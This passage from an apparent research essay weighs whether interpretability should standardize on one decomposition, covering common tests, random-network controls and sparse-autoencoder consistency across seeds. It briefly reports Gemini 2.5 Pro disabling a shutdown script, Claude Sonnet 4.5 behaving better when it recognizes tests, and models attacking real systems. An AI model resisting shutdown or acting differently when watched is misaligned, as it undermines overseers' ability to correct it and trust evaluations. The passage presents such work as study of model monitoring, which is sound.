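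The effect is also more fragile than it first seemed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that hearing less helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. In Zollman's simulations, the old option worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of hearing less fell below two percentage points when the new option worked 51 percent of the time, and was gone at 52.5 percent.

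Limiting communication between researchers could make finding the better option take much longer. With 100 researchers and options as close as Zollman's, groups that shared everything found the better option in 99.1 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Groups whose members heard only from neighbors found it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

It is hard to say whether interpretability falls within the narrow range where Zollman's effect occurs. Some decompositions have only a few groups working on them, which makes an unlucky early rejection more likely. But in Zollman's model, an option that everyone has abandoned produces no evidence. In interpretability, a group can easily run many tests on a model, and a benchmark can compare several methods at once, so a method can keep producing evidence after most people have stopped using it.

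Rosenstock and colleagues don't think researchers should hide results from each other. They would rather have some stubborn researchers keep testing the unpopular option, or have the field require more data before rejecting an option. This is good advice for interpretability, and it removes some of the conflict between sharing and diversity. Groups could freely share dictionaries, labels and results, provided some of them kept working on less popular decompositions.

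In every model that Rosenstock and colleagues examined, a group needs a period of disagreement before it settles. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by keeping more solutions under consideration while the group is deciding. But that period is supposed to end, so Zollman's result is a reason not to standardize too soon and doesn't support keeping several decompositions forever. Keeping them permanently would need a different justification, such as that different purposes require different parts.

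### What diversity costs

If researchers keep several decompositions, each one will get less work. In the ten-group example, B has a 32 percent chance with three groups and would have a 48 percent chance with all ten. Scaling Bushnaq and colleagues' method of splitting the weights to models of the size people use would take a lot of effort, and much of the available effort is going into SAEs.

Supporters of keeping several decompositions also have to accept that findings from different methods often won't build on one another. A group that studies neurons or weights can't build on a result about an SAE feature until someone works out whether that feature corresponds to a set of neurons, a piece of the weights, or neither. Going from two methods to five raises the number of such comparisons from one to ten.

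The argument from division of labor has a more basic weakness when applied to interpretability. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether a method's answer is right, but interpretability researchers often can't. If thousands of explanations can pass the same test, two methods may produce different answers that both pass, and researchers will have maintained a second method without knowing when to rely on it. The benefit of keeping several decompositions therefore depends on how well the field's tests can separate good explanations from bad ones.

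## The case for common tests with free choice of method

If researchers could reliably tell good explanations from bad ones, they could each use whatever decomposition they liked and compare results afterwards. Supporters of common tests hope to make this possible, but they have different tests in mind. Some want a set of good practices or a common statistical framework, while others mainly want to see whether a method solves a practical problem.

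### Guidelines that anyone can revise

Peer review didn't resolve the conflict between the two papers that Lan and colleagues describe. To catch such problems sooner, they propose supplementing peer review with "continuous reviewing". Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, half-finished results and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could respond at any time.

A lot of this checking already happens, but the results are hard to find. Lan and colleagues mention a well-known account of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. A researcher retested it with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment under a blog post, so someone who read only the original paper would not know about it.

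Guidelines would grow out of these discussions. Someone would propose a rule, such as "run test X", with evidence that the test matters. Others would argue for or against it, and professional auditors could consult the debate when choosing their own rules. Many guidelines, such as testing on random examples instead of hand-picked ones, would apply to any decomposition. Others would depend on the method a researcher chose. For instance, anyone who claims that an SAE feature represents a concept should check that it is active on all examples of the concept, because a more specific feature sometimes activates on some of them instead.

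Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary hospital, where researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The researchers changed the symptoms in a patient's description, restored one component's original activation at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer "urgent" rose. The auditors repeat the experiment but measure the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", and several components no longer seem to matter.

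For example, suppose the model can also answer "unclear", and its raw scores are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "not urgent" and 2 for "unclear". The model calculates each answer's probability by raising e to the power of that answer's score and dividing by the sum of the results for all three answers. Restoring a component lowers the score for "unclear" from 2 to 0 and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

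Probability of "urgent" before: e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²) = 0.21

Probability of "urgent" after: e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.42

The probability of "urgent" doubles because the component made "unclear" less likely, but the model favors "urgent" over "not urgent" no more than before. Researchers can make this mistake with neurons, SAE features or any other components, so they could agree on the better measure without agreeing on which components to use.

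Lan and colleagues also want to trace each claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. In the hospital example, the claim depends on the assumption that a higher probability of "urgent" means the model has moved toward "urgent" and away from "not urgent". If someone showed this was false, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. Language models would do much of the tracing, and people would check their work. This is the most speculative part of the proposal. Researchers often disagree about what a claim depends on, so Lan and colleagues would let them keep separate dependency maps. That is sensible, but separate maps won't settle many disputes.

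One precedent cited for this approach comes from biology. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In 2001 biologists published a reporting standard called MIAME (minimum information about a microarray experiment), which sets out the least that a laboratory should report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare its results. MIAME leaves biologists free to choose how they analyze their data.

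The comparison is only partly right, because MIAME covers what biologists report, while many of the proposed guidelines cover which experiments researchers run. Reporting the seed of a training run takes almost no effort, but repeating the run with several seeds can take a lot of compute. Those guidelines may be closer to GRADE, another of their precedents, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence from studies.

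### Too strict, too early or too slow?

One objection is that standards would restrict researchers and suit some projects better than others. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only the minimum, that each should be supported by a reason and evidence, and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary. If researchers can't run a check, they should treat their conclusions as more uncertain. But some of the paper's example guidelines are far from minimal. One would require researchers to rerun published experiments with small changes, and another would require every confirmed claim to pass three causal tests on unfamiliar kinds of data. A small group with a new decomposition might be unable to meet either requirement.

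Lan and colleagues think researchers have learned enough to begin drafting standards, although other critics may think the field is too young. They agree that its loose early years were useful, and they expect the first drafts to be imperfect and to show where people disagree. If researchers wait, the field may grow too large and varied to organize. Agreeing early on tests is also less risky than agreeing early on a decomposition, because a group with an unpopular decomposition can still show good results on the common tests unless those tests are biased against it.

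General approaches last longer than particular techniques, much as good programming habits have outlasted many programming tools. If so, common tests can stay useful even if methods change too fast for a standard method to keep up. There is decent evidence for this. In 2018 researchers randomized a network's weights and found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still gave similar results. In 2025 others ran much the same check on SAEs and found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. The check was still useful seven years later on a different kind of method, whereas Google DeepMind changed its SAE recipe between the first and second Gemma Scope.

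The platform also needs active users, which it doesn't have yet. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, to make a point. At the usual threshold, about five in every hundred tests on pure noise look like discoveries.

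*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability, where several popular methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones when applied to an untrained language model. Random activations still carry some information about the words in a review. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the network itself computes whether a review is positive.

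The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measured errors. An explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over all questions q

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. One example of a question is what the network would output if one neuron were set to zero. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. Several existing tests are versions of this formula.

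| Existing test | Questions | Explanations considered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Does this input have a certain property? | Linear rules for reading the property from activations | Wrong classifications |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output if everything outside the circuit is removed? | Subsets of the network's parts | Difference between output probabilities |
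| Interchange interventions | What does the network output if one part takes its value from another input? | Ways of matching an algorithm's steps to parts of the network | Wrong predictions |

As the table shows, an accurate probe and a faithful circuit are evidence about different questions, so neither confirms or contradicts the other. To compare decompositions fairly, researchers could therefore keep the questions and the measure of error the same, and change only whether the explanations use neurons, SAE features or pieces of the weights.

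The choice of questions matters a great deal. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, that both copy its input, and the network outputs 1 if either is on. The next table shows the network's output when the input is 1, and what three explanations predict.

| Change to the network | Actual output | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
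| A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If researchers test only what happens with no change and with both neurons off, all three explanations look perfect. If they also switch off one neuron at a time, only "either is enough" has no errors. Researchers who considered only single-neuron explanations would find that even the best ones get a quarter of the answers wrong, a sign that they should consider other kinds. The paper recommends reporting this remaining error and, when several explanations do equally well, reporting all of them.

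By asking better questions, researchers could narrow down the thousands of explanations they found for tiny networks. But a large network allows an enormous number of interventions, and nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between competing explanations.

The paper also recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights, with only some of its layers reset, or partway through training. This can take little compute, since a result from the trained network that beats the results from 20 random ones has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. When the researchers compared probes with random networks in this way, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller.

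These tests should appeal even to someone who believes each network has one true decomposition, because identifying it would require evidence that rules out the alternatives. The paper doesn't recommend the framework for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses.

### Treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose which kinds of explanation to consider, as long as they report the choice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to test that choice too. If a group finds a neuron that responds to a concept, it should check whether the network's other neurons contain the same information. Neuroscientists ran a similar check in the prefrontal cortex. When they excluded the cells that individually responded to parts of a task, they could still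 read those parts from the remaining cells. A group that finds a pattern spread across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to explain the behavior.

Hu and colleagues also separate claims that researchers often confuse. A network can contain information without using it, and a part can affect the output without doing the job that researchers assign to it. For example, zebra finches sing abnormally when researchers temporarily silence one brain area, but they recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate effect comes at least partly from disturbing other areas, so it doesn't show that singing depends on the silenced one. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove some of their components. To show what a part does, researchers need to predict which later quantities will change, which won't, and when.

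This would be a useful common way of reporting. A group could say that its evidence shows a feature is present and affects the output, but doesn't yet show what the feature does. But Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each claim needs, so two groups could follow their advice and still disagree about whether neurons or SAE features were the right parts.

### Starting from a practical task

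Some researchers would rather judge methods by what people can do with them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains the change. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail.

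For example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using a decomposition.

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Recent models show behaviors worth studying directly, such as recognizing when someone is testing them. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team was also disappointed by the field's progress toward complete explanations. It had spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs, but couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tasks, and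 made SAEs a lower priority after the poor results it reported in March 2025. It still considers them useful for discovering things nobody knew to look for.

They also describe an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The researchers got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

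A common task can also compare methods that share no parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons changed models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents that used activation translators were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools.

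Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year after Google DeepMind's. For years its main goal had been to decompose models completely and explain how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult to produce, and current models have created more urgent work. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" during the attacks. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss warning signs. The team already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text.

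Two of the groups best able to produce a complete decomposition no longer make it their main goal, though neither has shown that it is impossible. This weakens the case for standardizing on one now. Lindsey isn't proposing a common test, however, and the team still does basic research.

### When a task stops tracking the goal

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically. They recommend trying to break the method, testing it on different kinds of data, and replacing the task if it stops tracking the goal. These are good habits, but they rely on researchers anticipating the right failure. The detector's makers would need examples of strategic lying,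 which may be the hardest to find.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit shows another way a task can mislead. Many directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but some didn't bring back the bad behavior. A researcher who measured only whether the model mentioned the test would have counted all of them as successes. Choosing whichever direction caused the most bad behavior would have been worse, since that direction might simply have made the model misbehave. Jack Lindsey's team, which did this work, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of letting them guide the research.

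One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that a focus on impact steers researchers away from deep science, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers who judge their work by both understanding and practical success will end up caring only about practical success. One of its examples is the activation translators, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

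Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether others who weren't told it can find it, or use an explanation to predict the effect of a small change to a prompt. They would also welcome a complicated method from more ambitious research if it did better on such tasks. Their reply mostly answers the worry about understanding, but a method that needs ten more years of development won't do well on today's tasks yet, and if everyone judged methods this way, few people would spend ten years developing one.

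### Tests that favor one kind of part

Common tests can also favor one decomposition without anyone intending it. If the test is reconstruction error, neurons automatically score best because their error is zero. Randomly rotating the activations, one of the checks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is biased against neurons. A rotation mixes the neurons together, so a claim about a single neuron will usually fail, while a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations can learn the rotated direction and do as well as before.

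Practical tasks also favor some methods over others. If researchers know which concept they are looking for and have examples of it, a probe or a single direction will often be enough, but a labelled dictionary has an advantage when they don't know what to look for. Lan and colleagues' example definitions are also biased, since they define a feature by its causal role in a higher-level explanation. By that definition, a direction from an SAE isn't a feature until somebody finds out what it does.

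*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that under its framework researchers could still choose a task that favors their preferred explanation, but says they would have to report the choice, so readers could treat it as an assumption. Lan and colleagues would let anyone publicly challenge a biased guideline. Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing the bias, which is difficult when most researchers use the same kind of decomposition and treat its strengths as the criteria for a good explanation.

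A stronger safeguard would be to have supporters of each decomposition propose some of the tests, and to publish every method's results on all of them. Neurons might do best on some tests and SAEs on others. Researchers would then have to choose a method for each purpose, which this position allows. The results would still depend on the quality of the tests, and it isn't clear that even SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs alone, ranks them reliably.

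## Whether separate groups can recover the same features

Researchers can test a decomposition without agreeing on what a good explanation looks like, by retraining the dictionary from a different seed and checking whether the same features come back. If they don't, the dictionary makes a poor standard, because its features depend partly on the seed. Neurons don't have this problem because they are already fixed in the trained model.

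Several teams have now run this check on SAEs, and their headline numbers look contradictory.

### Thirty percent or 0.80?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. When they trained two TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features each on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features in one SAE also appeared in the other.

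Two runs list their features in different orders, so the first step is to pair up the features. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose did this twice, once with the encoder's directions, which determine when a feature switches on, and once with the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

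Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for a smaller model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored well, but the feature it was paired with in another run responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

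Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They want the field to prioritize consistency across runs so that other groups can replicate findings and reuse labels. Consistency would also give outsiders some reason to trust features that a company trained on private text. They tell critics who fear this would stifle exploration that one run is fine for exploring, but that claims about safety need features with measured stability. The conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), asks researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

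Their measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For dictionaries A and B with n features each, it is:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over all one-to-one pairings

A score of 1 means that every feature has a partner pointing in the same or exactly the opposite direction, since the score ignores sign. The best TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language model activations.

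A small example shows why 0.80 and 30 percent are hard to compare. Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The best pairing matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its average is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.82. But A2 and B2 fall below the 0.7 threshold, so only two of the three features count as shared, even though the partial match between A2 and B2 still counts toward the average. The share could be lower still under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoder directions to agree.

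The measure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 83 percent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and the average was 0.82. For the average to be that high, at least about 54 percent of all pairs must have been above 0.7. That is more than the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found on the same small model, Pythia-160M, although their rule also tested the encoder.

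| Study | Model | Features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | MCC 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | MCC 0.79 |

The two teams also trained their dictionaries differently. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as a dictionary gets larger and as more features are active at once. Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary was half as large. They tried six settings, from 20 to 640 active features per input, and reported the most consistent one, which was 20. That is a fair way to show what is achievable, but it is weak evidence about the dictionaries people normally train. Longer training improves agreement, so training on 500 million tokens, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion, should have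 lowered Song and colleagues' result. The activations differed too, since Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP, while Song and colleagues used the running state that passes from layer to layer.

The papers report conflicting results on which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that standard ReLU SAEs depended less on the seed than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, with scores of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for standard SAEs. (They describe the 30 percent result as coming from standard SAEs, but it came from TopK, so the choice of TopK can't explain the difference between the two papers' results.) Song and colleagues' standard SAEs probably scored lower because many of their features almost never fired. Such features point in roughly arbitrary directions, which lowers the average. It would be a mistake to make either type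 the standard because of its reputation for stability, since other training choices can reverse the ranking.

### What the uniqueness theorem requires

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. They adapt a theorem from dictionary learning, an older field that studies how to recover hidden parts from their sums. Under the right conditions, any two dictionaries that fit the same data are identical except for the order and scale of their features.

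One condition is that every activation is a sum of at most k features, and another is that both dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly. Each dictionary must also satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different combinations of at most k features never add up to the same activation. In the earlier two-neuron example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is either 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. The spark condition therefore fails when two features are allowed at a time, though it holds when only one is.

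Finally, the features must appear in the data in enough different combinations. The theorem guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from a dictionary of d. For the Pythia dictionary, with 16,384 features and 20 active, that is about 10¹³³ examples, while the training run had 5 × 10⁸. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real SAEs also never reach zero error. So the theorem shows that a large dictionary can in principle be unique, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a particular dictionary for a real model is unique.

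The synthetic tests are more informative about this. Song and colleagues made artificial eight-dimensional activations by combining 16 known features, three at a time, and gave the TopK SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Its features matched the true ones with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Agreement between runs settled at similar values. The TopK SAE achieved this with 50,000 examples, although the theorem would have required 940,800 to guarantee recovery.

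Separate runs agreed less when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 features for 80 true ones, a dictionary still contained good matches for the true features (0.95), but agreement between runs fell to 0.77 because they filled the spare places differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model, or whether there is one.

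Agreement also depends on how common a feature is. In the Pythia dictionaries, the rarest group of features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. This is a problem for safety work because a feature for something a model seldom does, such as planning to deceive its users, may be among the rare ones.

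### Dictionaries of different sizes

Two groups might choose different dictionary sizes even if they agreed on everything else. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some size gives a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

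The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is now included twice. When a dictionary of 1,536 features was compared with one of 768, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On average, adding such features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarser.

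However, a larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features instead of just adding to them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with room for nine features could learn one for every combination and would need only the blue-square feature. Training rewards having fewer active features, so it favors the nine combinations, even if the network handles color and shape separately.

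Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, much smaller SAE (a "meta-SAE") on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of about four parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

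The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these parts leave out much of what the features contain. A feature for Einstein presumably includes something that "famous German scientist" doesn't. But the parts resembled features in ordinary SAEs of a similar size, which suggests that a large dictionary often combines what a small one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one for the task. A standard could still include a few sizes and a map between them, but picking a single size would mean choosing a level of detail by convention.

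### What changes from run to run

Some features reappear across training runs far more reliably than others, and an average over a dictionary doesn't show which. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent.

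Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. Unstable features also tended to track the surface of the text. Their labels mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

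Many unstable features weren't random either, because different runs found different directions within the same region of activation space. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No pair has a cosine above 0.67, so the runs share no features at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so each can describe any activation the other can, if strengths may be negative.

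Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial features. Features that pointed in unrelated directions were recovered almost every time, while 20 features squeezed into one plane were recovered in about a quarter of runs. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Groups that disagree about individual features may still agree about the space those features occupy, and for some purposes a standard could specify that space instead.

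Longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The unstable share fell at first but leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE helped more. A ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the main TopK SAE. JumpReLU, the type used in the first Gemma Scope, was a better compromise. With about 88 percent of the variance explained, 3 percent of its features were unstable, compared with 8 percent for a TopK SAE.

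The most practical remedy is to pool features from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many dictionaries, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and performed comparably on SAEBench. An organization planning a shared release could do this once for everybody, though it would need to do several training runs. Some of the features drifted toward less stable directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

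### The same dictionary can give different readings

Two groups with nearly the same dictionary could still disagree about which features are active on a given input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M whose dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, much like Song and colleagues' result. Yet the number of features active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.40. Each SAE used 40 features per input, so two runs typically had about 23 in common.

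In the earlier example, one encoder could describe the activation (3, 4) with two features and another with one, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder of this kind always exists. They also prove that the features and their strengths become nearly unique if reconstruction is good enough, features that may fire together point in sufficiently different directions, and the data combine features in enough ways.

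Nelson and colleagues redesigned the SAE with these conditions in mind. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.40 to 0.63 but slightly worsened reconstruction. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on similar directions produced an overlap of 0.997 on simple synthetic data, but only 0.38 on Pythia. They suspect that training fails to find the solution, although the encoder could represent it.

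Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler method, penalizing large weights. On the even smaller Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. Turning a feature up also changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0 percent of attempts, up from 6.3 percent.

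But about 90 percent of the features died during training. In the steering comparison, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. If 35 percent of those were shared, that is about 600 features, compared with about 330 for 2 percent of the full dictionary. The proportion of shared features rose at least seventeenfold, but their number may have only roughly doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, and they haven't yet compared theirs with an SAE that was small from the start. Rewarding consistency alone would encourage researchers to train dictionaries that leave more out.

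### Agreement isn't truth

A method can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are correct. The easiest way to get perfect agreement is to fix the random seed, but that agreement isn't evidence about the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so features that seem to match across its dictionaries may do so partly for that reason.

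Less obvious errors can also repeat across runs. In the example of colors and shapes, every run might learn the nine combinations because training always favors few active features. Song and colleagues warn that an SAE limited to too few active features can find a consistent but incomplete set. Agreement is then high but reconstruction is poor, which is a good reason to report both.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the labels could still score well. Checking consistency across runs therefore revealed a problem that the label scores did not show. But all the runs in such a test share the same text, dictionary size and type of SAE, so the test can't reveal errors that come from those choices.

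Two runs can disagree without both being wrong. In Song and colleagues' test, which used dictionaries of 160 features to recover 80 true ones, each dictionary contained close matches to the true features, and the runs disagreed partly because of the extra features. Nelson and colleagues argue that a method that gives different answers each time can't be reliably finding the true one. This is right for the dictionary as a whole, but a feature that recurs across runs deserves more confidence than one that doesn't, even if the rest of the dictionary is unstable.

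### How much agreement is enough?

The answer depends on how people want to use the features. If everyone loads the same released file, including its encoder, they don't need different seeds to produce the same features.

Copying a label from one dictionary to another requires that particular feature to match, so a high average across features isn't enough. A cosine similarity of 0.7 seems a reasonable starting threshold. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Someone should still check the copied label against passages that activate the new feature.

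Repeating an intervention requires a much closer match. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 along one group's feature, and a second group removes that component's projection onto its own version of the feature. If the cosine between the two directions is c, a length of 10 × √(1 − c²) remains. At a cosine of 0.7, that is 7.1, so most of the feature survives. At 0.95 it is 3.1, and at 0.99 it is 1.4. Even this small remainder could affect later layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sensibly suggests reporting how many feature pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output, as well as how many have a high cosine. In the image model it studied, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11.

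An explanation that involves several features can be reproduced only if all of them reappear. If each of five features had a 42 percent chance of reappearing, independently of the others, all five would reappear about 1 percent of the time. For all five to reappear 90 percent of the time, each would need about a 98 percent chance. The important features in an explanation are probably more stable than average, but this is still hard to achieve. Groups that want to compare which features fire on a prompt also need their encoders to agree, and an overlap of 0.40 is too low for that.

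The hardest claim to support is that a model has no feature for something, such as deceiving its users. Even if runs agree closely, they could all have missed the same feature. Low agreement weakens the claim further. With a third of one dictionary's features missing from eight others, an auditor who searched only one dictionary and found nothing would have learned very little. A more convincing search would cover several seeds, several dictionary sizes and at least one method other than an SAE.

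## Whether shared features make results comparable

Two groups that load the same released dictionary have the same features, regardless of the seed. A dispute about some very small networks suggests that this would do less to make their findings comparable than supporters of a shared dictionary expect.

### Two accounts of the same small networks

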